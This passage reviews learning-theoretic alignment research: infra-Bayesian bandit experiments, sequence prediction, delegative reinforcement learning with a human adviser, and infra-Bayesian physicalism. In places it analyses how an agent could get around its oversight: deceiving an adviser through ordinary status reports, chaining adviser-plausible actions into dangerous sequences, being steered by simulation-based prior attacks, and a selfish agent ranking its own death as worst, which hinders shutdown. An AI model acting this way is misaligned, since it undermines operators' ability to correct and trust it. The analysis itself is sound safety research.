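Neither agent learns anything here, and their regret depends on the benchmark. Aryal and colleagues compare each agent with the best arm in the actual environment. If that environment pays 0.7 coins on arm 1 and 0.4 on arm 2, the infra-Bayesian agent earns 0.3 less than the best arm every round, or 300 coins less over 1,000 rounds. It has no regret when compared with the maximin value of 0.4. The paper describes its regret bounds as linear, meaning they grow in proportion to time, but doesn't prove a regret theorem.

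The agent also chose correctly in a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. The agent took only the closed box, which is the better choice if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But its designers had given it the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so there was no uncertainty. Any agent that compared the expected rewards of whole policies would have made the same choice.

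The most informative experiment uses what the paper calls a trap bandit. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The reported figures are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss on each pull and runs of 100 rounds. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and prepares for the worse of the two possibilities.

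| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian who wrongly thinks that risk is rare, but no better than one with the right prior. The Bayesian's mistake also has to be fairly large for this advantage to appear. The dangerous arm has an expected reward of 0.7 minus ten times the probability of a risky world, and the other arm has an expected reward of 0.3, so a Bayesian who puts that probability above 4% avoids the dangerous arm too. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means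 that its caution led it to pull the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, so it gained almost nothing from telling the arms apart.

No mistake in this bandit is permanent, despite its name. After losing 1,000, an agent plays the next round as usual, so the experiment doesn't test the irreversibility condition. The experiment is also very small, with two arms and four possible worlds, all written in by hand. Scaling the method to large hypothesis classes, or to tasks with states, remains future work.

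### Languages for larger worlds

A useful world model must describe many interacting parts, and nobody can list all the possible worlds by hand. One approach is a compositional language, in which short descriptions combine into longer ones and the same part can appear many times. Kosoy has recently studied such languages in a simpler setting, where a learner only predicts the next symbol in a sequence.

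Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, looks for predictors that are fast, have provable mistake bounds, and eventually predict rich classes of sequences almost perfectly. Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable predictor, has the last two properties, but no computer can run it. Deep learning is fast and predicts well in practice, but has few rigorous mistake bounds.

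If computing time didn't matter, a predictor could easily make few mistakes for a suitable language. It could list every sequence that has a short description and matches the symbols so far, then predict the next symbol by majority vote. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of the listed sequences. But the list may contain exponentially many sequences.

Kosoy's algorithm instead takes the vote over earlier positions in the sequence. It uses LZ77, a standard compression method, to split the sequence into factors, each either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has appeared before. To predict the next symbol, it finds every earlier occurrence of the current factor and counts one vote per occurrence for the symbol that followed. On a sequence of n symbols and m factors, it makes at most m·(1 + log₂ n) mistakes.

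The algorithm makes at most about 600 mistakes on the first million symbols of the Fibonacci word, because they split into 29 factors. The word is built in stages, starting with 0 and 01. Each later stage joins the previous two, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on, and about 30 steps produce more than a million symbols. The algorithm also runs quickly, because it stores the factors rather than the whole history.

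Joining pieces end to end doesn't naturally describe interleaved patterns, such as one rule for Mondays and another for Tuesdays. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) introduces a richer language of equations between evenly spaced positions. This language has a polynomial-time predictor with a similar mistake bound, but no useful limit on the predictor's memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restricts how patterns can interleave, and gives a predictor that needs little memory and runs in nearly linear time on highly structured sequences. Whether richer languages must require more computing resources is an open problem.

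Unlike Appel and Kosoy's class, these languages can easily describe the cleaner who blocks the office corridor on alternate days. But they describe each sequence completely. In the earlier string, every even-numbered bit is zero and the learner can find no pattern in the others. Those other bits create so many factors that the bound allows at least half a million mistakes in a million symbols, which is no better than guessing. The predictor may still learn the zeros, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

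*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) allows hypotheses that leave some outcomes open. The learner may predict several labels, and the prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. If that hypothesis allows only rain or snow tomorrow, "rain or snow" is correct whichever occurs, but "rain or sunshine" is wrong even if it rains. For the string of bits, the learner can predict 0 at even positions and "0 or 1" elsewhere.

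For every hypothesis class in this setting, the best possible bound on mistakes over N rounds is constant, grows like √N or grows like N, up to logarithmic factors. A class with few unavoidable mistakes could still take too long to learn, as the map of acquaintances example shows for bandits. A language for world models would have to combine partial descriptions, reusable parts and a fast learner. It would also have to cover actions, and finding the best action is already NP-hard for a cube of dials.

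## A regret bound that names a human adviser: learning in the presence of irreversible mistakes

None of the regret bounds described so far covers a mistake that the learner can never undo. The difficulty appears with only two possible worlds. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and the learner presses one in every round. In world 1, pressing A even once destroys the machine, while B is harmless. In world 2, the effects are reversed. The learner receives a reward of 1 in each round with a working machine and 0 in each round with a broken one.

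The learner has seen nothing when it makes its first choice, so it presses A with the same probability q in both worlds. Compared with someone who knows which button is safe, it loses at least q·T over T rounds in world 1 and at least (1 − q)·T in world 2. These bounds add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. More data, more computing time or a better algorithm can't help, because the damage may happen before the first observation.

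Credal sets don't help either. If each world is a separate hypothesis, the proof applies unchanged. If a single credal set contains both, the most the learner can guarantee is half the maximum reward, which it gets by tossing a coin. It then has no regret, but it still destroys the machine half the time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a similar pair of worlds, in which the first move leads to Heaven or Hell.

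Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways of avoiding the problem. One is to assume there are no traps, and the other is to divide time into episodes. Some episodic theorems assume the machine is repaired after each episode. Others assume it stays broken, but compare the learner in each episode with the best policy for the machine's present condition. A learner that destroys the machine in the first episode then has no regret in later ones, because no policy could earn any reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for this kind of guarantee over general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

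### Why planning around traps is hard

A Bayesian agent still has a best plan in such a world. If it gives world 1 a 90% probability, it should press B and accept a 10% chance of disaster. But finding the best plan, or even one close to it, is NP-hard in general, and a small construction shows why.

Suppose a spacecraft's computer has to set 100 switches on or off, in order. One of 400 equally likely faults is present. Any one of three settings would fix a given fault, such as switch 4 on, switch 31 off or switch 77 on. Once the computer makes a setting that fixes the fault, the craft is safe for good. If it sets all 100 switches without fixing the fault, the craft is lost. Until the fault is fixed, the computer sees the same thing whichever fault is present, so its plan is just a list of 100 settings.

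Finding a list that fixes all 400 faults is an instance of 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem. If such a list exists, the best plan always saves the craft. Any list that misses a fault saves it at most 399 times in 400. So a planner whose chance of saving the craft was always less than 0.25 percentage points below the best possible would find a list that fixes every fault whenever one exists. A fast planner of this kind for puzzles of every size would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. If the computer could recover a lost craft and try again, the problem would be easy, since random settings fix any given fault with probability 7/8.

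Fast algorithms for Bayesian agents exist, but their guarantees have a different form. An algorithm by Ng and a co-author performs nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a modest number of steps, with high probability. This guarantee doesn't protect the spacecraft during those first steps, and an algorithm that loses the craft can still satisfy it, because no policy does better once the craft is lost.

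### Handing over a decision

The learner cannot tell from the two-button problem itself which button is safe, so it needs prior knowledge. A person who can already do a task knows how to avoid its traps, but may be unable to write that knowledge down. Kosoy therefore lets the agent choose, in every round, between acting and handing the decision to an adviser, whose action affects the world just as the agent's would. The agent then sees the adviser's action and the resulting state. The intended uses include operating a spaceship, surgery and rescue work, where no simulation is good enough to train on.

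The adviser must be "ε-sane", which means meeting two requirements in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that reduces the reward obtainable in the long run.
- The adviser takes some action that is best in the long run with a probability above ε.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one specifies how every action changes the state and how likely the adviser is to take that action. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. One hypothesis must be exactly right about both the world and the adviser, so the theorem is a Bayesian result for the realizable setting, not an infra-Bayesian one.

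The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that is best in the long run under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If the adviser might take the same action in this state under all of them, the agent goes ahead. If the adviser would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
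3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and on anything the adviser did, then discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates to the adviser when no action passes. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, no action that leads into a trap can pass the check, because a sane adviser never enters a trap.

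For example, suppose the machine has a third button that makes it idle, which is always safe and gives a reward of 0.5. The adviser knows which of the other two buttons is safe, but is timid and presses it only 10% of the time, idling otherwise.

Suppose the agent begins by drawing the world in which its policy is to press A. In the other world the adviser would never press A, so the agent delegates. The adviser will probably idle, which is equally likely in both worlds and so teaches the agent nothing. After about ten delegations on average, the adviser presses B. It would never do this if B were fatal, so the agent now knows which world it is in, and it presses B itself from the next interval at the latest.

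| Learner | Expected regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| Any learner without an adviser | At least 500,000 in one of the worlds |
| Delegates every decision | 450,000 |
| Kosoy's algorithm, with intervals of 18 rounds | Less than 9 |

The agent needs only one piece of information from its adviser, and it ends up doing far better than the adviser does. If the adviser pressed the safe button 1% of the time, the agent would delegate about 100 times and lose about 50.

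### The bound

The theorem counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, using a discount factor γ. Write H for 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds that matter. If H is large enough, then under every hypothesis on the list the total regret is at most

C·(N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + K)·(m + 1))^(1/4)·H^(3/4).

Here K is the number of actions, m measures how much loss a reversible mistake can cause, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. Regret grows more slowly than H, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero even though some mistakes are permanent. The number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4), except for a small probability that the agent needs more. If H becomes 10,000 times as large, the agent makes about ten times as many delegations.

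The factor 1/ε comes from the information that each delegation provides. Typically, the agent delegates because it wants to take an action that the adviser takes with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is following, but never takes under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so watching the adviser reduces the agent's uncertainty by an amount proportional to η·ε on average. That uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to ln N/(η·ε).

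Raising the threshold η reduces delegations but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the probability of this by roughly η·N. If that happens, nothing prevents the agent from entering a trap. The theorem therefore allows a bounded risk of entering a trap, and the recommended η shrinks as H grows. For the machine with a million rounds, the recommended η is about 4%. The agent in that example can't discard the true hypothesis, because its beliefs go straight from even odds to certainty.

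Even for this machine the bound is loose. With C set to 1 and H to a million, it allows a regret of about 170,000, while the true regret is below 9. The dependence on N makes the bound much looser for larger problems. With ten hypotheses, five actions, an ε of 0.1 and an m of 9, it rules out nothing until H exceeds about 345 million, or more than 650 years at one decision a minute. If the agent is unsure about ten independent yes-or-no facts, it needs 1,024 hypotheses, and the threshold rises to about 10²¹ rounds. By contrast, Appel and Kosoy's bound for episodes depends only logarithmically on the number of hypotheses.

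Another essay in the same line of work, *Dimensional regret without resets*, gives a bound without episodes but excludes traps. The bound requires that no action can ever lose long-term value, which is stronger than requiring that none does so on average.

### The adviser as a premise

The delegation theorem's membership assumption is more demanding than that of the infra-Bayesian theorems, because it requires an exact description of the world and of a person's habits. But the theorem is closer to the form a safety case needs, because its main assumption is about identifiable people and it also covers permanent failures. The operator of a power station could write, "In every state the station can reach, the shift engineers never cause lasting damage, and they take a best action at least one time in ten." A reviewer could test this against incident records and simulator exercises. Most other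 theorems would instead require the false assumption that the station contains no traps.

The benchmark also helps because it is the best policy for the true world, so no policy has a higher expected reward. High rewards therefore can't offset a risk of disaster, as they can when the benchmark is the maximin value, and a small enough regret bound limits the chance of an early catastrophe.

Kosoy's framework originally dealt with the values condition too. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the adviser knows the reward, so the agent has to learn what to pursue as well as what to avoid. But the regret bound required the best action to be the adviser's most likely choice. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* relaxed this requirement for agents that can see the reward themselves. The timid adviser, who usually idles, meets only the relaxed requirement.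 However, the operator then has to argue separately that the reward the agent sees is the right one.

### When the adviser is wrong

The adviser may often be mediocre, but must never take an action that destroys long-term value. Human engineers don't meet that standard. If an engineer has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each delegation, ten delegations carry a risk of about 1%, which might be tolerable. The larger danger is that the agent treats any action the adviser takes as proven safe.

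Suppose an engineer once takes a shortcut that has a 1% chance of wrecking the station, and the station survives. The agent rules out every hypothesis in which the shortcut is dangerous, because under those hypotheses a sane adviser would never have taken it. The agent may then take the shortcut whenever it saves time. The station has a 37% chance of surviving 100 uses, and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Hypotheses in which the engineer sometimes errs would describe people better, but the theorem doesn't allow them.

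Unfamiliar states are a problem even for a careful engineer. The agent may take any action that the adviser might take, so it can combine these actions into sequences the adviser would almost never produce. If the engineer takes each of 20 steps one time in ten, they would complete the whole sequence by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts, but the agent can carry it out deliberately. The station may then be in a condition nobody has seen before. The theorem assumes that the engineer is still sane there, and incident records provide no evidence for this.

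Manipulation is harder to classify. In the model, the adviser's behaviour depends only on the current state, so if the agent can convince the engineer that a gauge is broken, that false belief has to be part of the state. The engineer must avoid traps in that state too, so someone who can be deceived into a fatal action doesn't qualify as a sane adviser. An operator might instead count the deception itself as a trap. This could work if deceiving the engineer requires an action that a sane adviser would never take, because the proof appears to need a sane adviser only in states reachable through safe actions. But an agent might mislead someone through the timing or wording of an ordinary status report, and the agent's check would allow the report because the engineer sends such reports too.

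*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that keeping an agent close to the predictions of a Bayesian model of a trusted person stops being reliable when the agent is advanced. An operator therefore has reason not to use such a model in place of the engineers to save their time. Kosoy's agent also relies on predictions of its adviser, but it consults the real person whenever its remaining hypotheses disagree about whether that person might take the action. This protects the agent only while one of those hypotheses is true.

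### Routes without an adviser

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a different source of prior knowledge, a set of actions that the designers already know to be safe. The agent explores only these at first. It may learn from them that other actions are safe too, and it can then explore those. Kosoy calls this the expanding safety envelope.

Suppose a boiler is known to be safe at 10 bar but bursts at some unknown higher pressure. Running it at 10 bar shows how much its walls stretch, which may rule out every hypothesis under which it would burst at 15. If so, the agent can run it at 15 bar, get a more informative reading, and keep raising the pressure in this way until it can learn nothing more from safe experiments. The proposed guarantee compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have found to be safe in this way.

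This benchmark can be low. On the machine with three buttons, idling is the only action known to be safe, and the agent learns nothing about A or B from it. The agent would idle forever and have no regret by this standard, although it would earn half of what Kosoy's delegating agent earns. The approach also has trouble with rich hypothesis classes, because they nearly always include some far-fetched hypothesis under which the boiler bursts at 15 bar. The agent then has to accept small risks, and Kosoy thinks guaranteeing any kind of optimality is then likely to be intractable. As a fallback, the agenda suggests a guarantee that takes effect whenever the agent's beliefs come close to a simpler set for which safe exploration works. It presents this as a direction for research, without a theorem.

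Another proposal limits trial and error to running programs, most of which have no permanent side effects, and uses the results to plan better in the outside world. This could make the spacecraft problem computationally easier, but no calculation can reveal which of two unlabelled buttons is fatal.

### An infra-Bayesian version

Nobody appears to have published an infra-Bayesian version of the delegation theorem. The agenda's 2023 list of infra-Bayesian results doesn't include one, and the learner Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 has neither states nor an adviser.

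Such a version could relax the least realistic assumption, that some hypothesis gives the exact probability of everything the adviser does. A hypothesis could instead specify only that the adviser never causes lasting damage and takes a best action at least 10% of the time. This is enough on the three-button machine. The agent delegates until the adviser presses A or B, which takes at most ten delegations on average, however the adviser's mood varies from day to day.

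A general theorem would need a new proof, because Kosoy's proof relies on measuring how much a Bayesian agent learns from each delegation about which hypothesis is true. The betting market that Appel and Kosoy use to form guesses might serve the same purpose, but they developed it for tasks that restart every episode. The benchmark would also become the maximin value, which would bring back the surplus problem.

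## Infra-Bayesian physicalism as a framework: what it defines and what it proves

Every theorem so far treats the agent as separate from its world, connected to it only by actions and observations. Researchers call this the Cartesian framework. But a real AI system is a program running on a computer that obeys the same physics as everything around it. In late 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Kosoy has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* bases a proposed alignment protocol, physicalist superimitation, on this framework.

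### The trouble with a privileged observer

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its observations. The laws of physics can't do this alone, because they describe particles and fields, not the pixels of a particular camera. Each hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate physical states into the agent's observations and its actions back into physics. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more information to write down than the laws of physics do.

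This distorts the agent's preference for simple hypotheses. In a 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI system's camera, so that every pixel turns black. One hypothesis is that physics stays the same. Another is that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes whenever all the pixels are black. A physicist would dismiss the second hypothesis because a law of nature that depended on one camera would be extremely complicated. But for a Cartesian agent, "all pixels black" is a very short description, so the second hypothesis is almost as simple as the first. If nobody has covered the camera before, the agent also has no past observations that count against the second hypothesis.

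A Cartesian agent also can't make sense of theories about its own origins. The theory of evolution gains support from explaining why people exist, but a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count this as evidence.

Kosoy and Appel also worry that someone could exploit bridge rules deliberately. Suppose a powerful agent in another possible universe simulates an AI system's surroundings and designs the simulation to have very short bridge rules. The hypothesis that the AI is in that simulation might then be much simpler than the truth. If its description is 500 bits shorter, a standard simplicity prior makes it 2^500 times as probable, and the AI may act to suit whoever runs the simulation. Physicalism should remove most of this advantage, although such attacks would still be possible.

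Finally, a Cartesian agent's reward normally depends on what it observes, which was the problem when the clinics stopped reporting malaria.

### Programs that the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel treat computations, rather than actions and observations, as basic. A computational universe is a list that gives an output for every program the agent considers, and Γ is the set of all such lists. With ten programs that each output yes or no, Γ contains 1,024 lists. At most one list gives the correct output for every program, but the agent can't run every program, so it doesn't know which list that is. Some programs never finish and so have no output. The lists assign them one anyway, which is harmless because nothing the agent sees could contradict it.

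The framework also has to express that the physical world is running a program. It does this with a subset of Γ, written α, that contains every computational universe compatible with what has physically happened. I'll call α the record. If every computational universe in the record agrees on a program's output, the physical world determines that output, and the program counts as running. For example, the universe runs the calculation 7 × 9 when someone types it into a working calculator or lays out 63 tiles in a 7-by-9 grid.

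A program can also run partially. Suppose programs P and Q each output 1 or 2, and the record contains two lists, one in which both output 1 and one in which both output 2. The physical world then determines that the outputs match, but not whether both are 1 or both are 2.

A physicalist hypothesis, Θ, is a set of joint distributions over computational universes and physical states. Each hypothesis may describe physics in its own terms, so one can use particles and another quantum fields. Θ is a credal set extended to include every distribution formed by removing some weight from one of its members, so the weights in a distribution may add up to less than 1.

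### The bridge transform on one program

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis about outputs and physical states, and derives which records are possible. Suppose there is only one program, and the agent has no idea whether it outputs 1 or 2, so Γ is {1, 2}. The possible records are {1} and {2}, which mean that the program runs, and {1, 2}, which means that it doesn't.

The transform permits a combination of output, record and physical state if the record contains the actual output and if Θ permits each output in the record together with that physical state.

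First, suppose a screen always shows the program's output. If the screen shows 1, the record {1} passes. The record {1, 2} fails, because Θ rules out an output of 2 when the screen shows 1. The same reasoning applies when the screen shows 2, so the program definitely runs.

Now suppose the screen is always blank. Θ permits a blank screen with either output, so the record {1, 2} passes and the program may not be running. But {1} and {2} pass too, so the transform doesn't rule out that the program is running.

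The physical state may also depend on the output only in part. Suppose a lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.3 if it is 2. Otherwise it is red. We can split the lamp's behaviour into two modes:

- With probability 0.4, the lamp ignores the program and is green three quarters of the time.
- With probability 0.6, the lamp shows the output, green for 1 and red for 2.

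This gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9 for an output of 1, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for an output of 2, as required. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the transform allows for "not run" is the overlap between the two distributions, which here is 0.4. So the program runs with probability at least 0.6.

Averaging hypotheses can destroy this information. Suppose the screen shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite number under another. The program runs under both. But if we average them with equal weights before applying the transform, both numbers are equally likely to appear on the screen whatever the program outputs, so the transform permits "not run". Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately and then average the results.

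### Why a single probability distribution won't do

The framework needs credal sets, and the blank screen shows why. For distributions, the transform's full test has three steps:

1. Change the outputs according to any fixed rule, such as replacing every 2 with a 1.
2. Discard every case in which the new output isn't in the record.
3. Ignore the records. What remains must belong to Θ.

A distribution has to pass for every possible rule. Suppose an ordinary Bayesian gives each output a probability of ½, so Θ contains only this distribution and versions of it with weight removed. The screen is always blank, so we would want the transform to permit "not run". Suppose also that we give probability c to cases where the output is 2 and the record is {1, 2}, and that cases with an output of 1 already have a total probability of ½. Replacing every 2 with a 1 raises that total to ½ + c. Θ permits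 at most ½, so c must be zero.

The same argument excludes an output of 1 with the record {1, 2}. So every full probability distribution that passes the test implies that the program is running, although nothing physical depends on the program. An infra-Bayesian who leaves the probability of each output open doesn't have this problem, because Θ then permits any total from 0 to 1.

Kosoy says informally that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes. An agent can meaningfully ask whether a program runs only if it has uncertainty about the program's output that it can't express as a probability.

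### How an agent finds and evaluates itself

The agent is a program that takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. It can find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room without using bridge rules. It compares the world in which its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand with the world in which its program responds by raising the right. If these worlds differ physically, the universe is running the agent's program with the red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

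On the physicalist view, the universe either runs a program with a given input or it doesn't, so the number of copies doesn't matter in this test. Kosoy defended this in the interview with Filan by asking when a computer counts as two. Two servers in different rooms might seem to run two copies of a program, but the count is less clear if they stand side by side, or if a single machine computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

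The agent's loss is a function of the actual computational universe γ and the record α. (Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of rewards here, so lower is better.) To evaluate a policy π, they apply the transform to each hypothesis, average the results according to the agent's prior, and keep only the distributions in which the agent's program behaves as π prescribes. The policy's score is the worst expected loss that remains:

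loss of π = max over permitted θ that follow π, of E_θ[L(γ, α)].

This step also fails with ordinary probabilities. If a hypothesis gives one policy a probability of 1, no distribution remains for any other policy, and the formula gives those other policies a loss of zero, so every action the agent was certain not to take would look perfect.

The program only has to follow π on real histories, which are those where the universe has run the agent's program at every earlier step and the program did what the history records. If someone runs the agent on a false memory of pressing a button it would never press, what the program does next doesn't affect whether it counts as following π. Kosoy and Appel chose this rule because an agent can't learn unless it can trust its memory, but they call the definition tentative.

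Infra-Bayesian physicalism also defines a measure of intelligence, the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as the agent's own. With base-2 logarithms, an agent scores 10 bits if a random policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well.

Because the loss concerns computations, it can cover things the agent never sees. The loss for an agent meant to produce diamonds could refer to programs that simulate the physics of carbon. For malaria, the designers would need a program that describes how the disease affects a person. If the clinics stop reporting, the disease still affects people's bodies, so the universe still runs that computation and the loss still counts it.

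This is an advance on a reward that depends only on observations, but the values condition is still hard to meet, because a person or a learning procedure has to find the right programs. Kosoy and Appel could define such losses for a world like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, but they left open how to define them for theories of physics that involve chance.

### The monotonicity principle

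The 2021 version has an odd consequence for what an agent can want. Suppose an agent decides whether to switch on a computer that runs the program with two possible outputs. The screen shows the output if the computer is on and is blank otherwise. One agent wants the program to run, and another wants it not to, perhaps because the program simulates someone in pain.

| The agent's loss | Switch the computer on | Leave it off, 2021 transform | Leave it off, 2025 transform |
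|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if the program doesn't run, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 if the program runs, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the 2021 transform, the second agent has no reason to leave the computer off. A blank screen permits the record {1, 2}, but it also permits {1} and {2}, in which the program runs anyway. The agent plans for the worst case, so it expects a loss of 10 whatever it does.

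For every hypothesis, if the 2021 transform permits a record, it also permits any smaller record that still contains the actual output, and a smaller record means that more programs run. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore behaves as if running more programs could never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

An agent can still prefer health to illness under this principle, for example by assigning a loss of 0 if the universe runs a healthy person's computation, 5 if it runs an ill person's, and 10 if it runs neither. But it can't rank any life, however terrible, as worse than no life at all. It must always treat the destruction of everything as the worst outcome, and it can never count the creation of another, disconnected world as bad on balance.

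Kosoy and Appel proposed that a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, should have a loss equal to that of its best-off copy. If one copy has a loss of 9 and another a loss of 2, the agent's loss is 2. Any selfish agent that obeys the principle ranks its own death as the worst outcome, which they noted would make it harder to get the agent to shut down.

The transform leaves "run" open so that adding detail to a description can only narrow the possibilities. Suppose the screen is blank but the voltages inside the computer encode the program's output. A description that mentions only the screen gives no sign that the program runs, while a more detailed one shows that it does. If the transform had ruled out "run" from the coarse description, the detailed description would contradict it.

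People can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. When a reader asked how the framework could then model humans, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know". Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible explanation was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since they had no evolutionary reason to be. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that people should accept its conclusions.

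In a toy model of an AI that had learned its user's losses, they argued that the practical damage would probably be small. The AI would choose wrongly between total destruction and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if things had already gone badly wrong. In a more realistic failure, the AI might create a separate world to suit each of several users and ignore that Alice's world contains things Bob considers atrocities.

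### The conservative transform

Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, presented a version without this restriction and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. The new transform takes the distributions that the old one permits and keeps only those whose records are as large as possible. It then adds back any changes of output that the records allow. For the blank screen, the largest record is {1, 2}, so the program doesn't run. For the screen that shows the output, the only possible records are {1} and {2}, so nothing changes. The agent that wants to prevent the program from running can now do so by leaving the computer off, as the last column of the table shows.

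Ogren calls this the conservative bridge transform and the original the liberal one. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason it must.

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can avoid simulating someone in pain, even inside its own reasoning. It can still use rough methods to narrow down the simulation's output, because a program counts as running only when its exact output is settled. However, an agent that tries to avoid running the wrong program may learn too little. Ogren suggests it might need permission to take this risk on a single trusted computer.

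Unlike the old liberal transform, the new conservative one can also replace a definite answer with its opposite when the agent learns more. Suppose the screen is blank and the agent at first knows nothing about the program's output, so the conservative transform gives "not run". If the agent then proves that the output is 1, its narrower hypothesis permits only the record {1}, so the program now counts as running. Under the liberal transform, both answers were possible at first, and the proof only excludes "not run".

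A partial defence is that the agent is itself part of the physical world, so once it knows the output, the world in that sense contains the answer. But the computer with informative voltages is harder to explain away. An agent whose model includes only the screen would wrongly conclude that no program is running, which could be a serious mistake if the agent is supposed to prevent suffering.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle says something true about learning. An agent can discover that a program is running, but it can never be confident that a program isn't, because the program might be running somewhere the agent hasn't looked.

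### What the propositions prove

Almost all of the proven results concern hypotheses and the transforms applied to them.

| Subject | What Kosoy and Appel (2021) or Ogren (2025) proved |
|---|---|
| Consistency with the original hypothesis | The liberal transform always exists, and ignoring the record gives back the hypothesis it started from |
| Repetition | Treating the record as the physical state and applying the transform again adds no new information |
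| More detail | Under the liberal transform, a narrower hypothesis or a more detailed description of physics never adds possibilities |
| Redundant programs | If some programs' outputs follow from those of others, the agent can leave them out and calculate them later |
| Combining hypotheses | In the 2025 version, mixtures and intersections of valid hypotheses are valid too |
| Dependence between programs | In the 2025 version, if the output of P determines whether Q runs, and P has two possible outputs, then P must run |
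| Performance of a learning agent | Nothing |

These results are evidence that the definitions are sensible. For instance, if repeating the transform kept producing new information, the transform could hardly be measuring which programs run. Ogren makes the same argument about the 2025 propositions but calls the evidence weak. The proofs cover only finite sets. Kosoy and Appel point out that with infinitely many physical states, a program can switch abruptly from running to not running as the physical differences between its outputs shrink to zero.

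The results that come closest to describing an agent's performance apply to worlds with a sharp boundary between agent and environment. Kosoy and Appel translate an ordinary infra-Bayesian hypothesis about such a world into a physicalist one and prove that every policy has the same worst-case expected loss under both, provided that the agent can't use its computer to simulate itself in situations that don't occur. This is an important check because a more general theory should agree with the old one where the old one works.

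A regret bound for ordinary hypotheses should therefore also hold for their physicalist translations, since regret depends only on the losses of policies. But this would give no new guarantee for the worlds that motivated the framework, in which the agent has no fixed boundary. The agreement can also fail in Newcomb-like problems. If a predictor simulates a selfish agent in a situation that never arises, the physicalist agent counts the simulation as something it experiences.

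None of the propositions provides an algorithm or bounds how much an agent loses while it learns. Kosoy and Appel had not even proved that agents can reach any finite level of intelligence on their scale, though they expected to do so in an infinite version of the theory. In a safety case, the framework would help to state the membership and values conditions, because its hypotheses can include the agent and its losses can cover things nobody observes. Without an algorithm or a bound, an operator couldn't yet check coverage, size or feasibility. The definitions are also far from something a computer could apply directly, since ten yes-or-no programs already give 2^1,024 possible records, or about 10^308.

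### Progress on the open problems

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel listed regret bounds as an open problem. They suggested starting with worlds where an experiment that causes the agent little loss reveals the true hypothesis, and where low regret should therefore be achievable. They also wanted a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses and a treatment of quantum physics.

Kosoy reviewed the work about a year later, around the end of 2022, after spending most of that year on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits. Kosoy reported little progress on physicalism's open problems, but no new difficulties with the framework. The conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences was still the strongest objection. The main development was the alignment protocol, which Kosoy considered the most promising approach to alignment so far.

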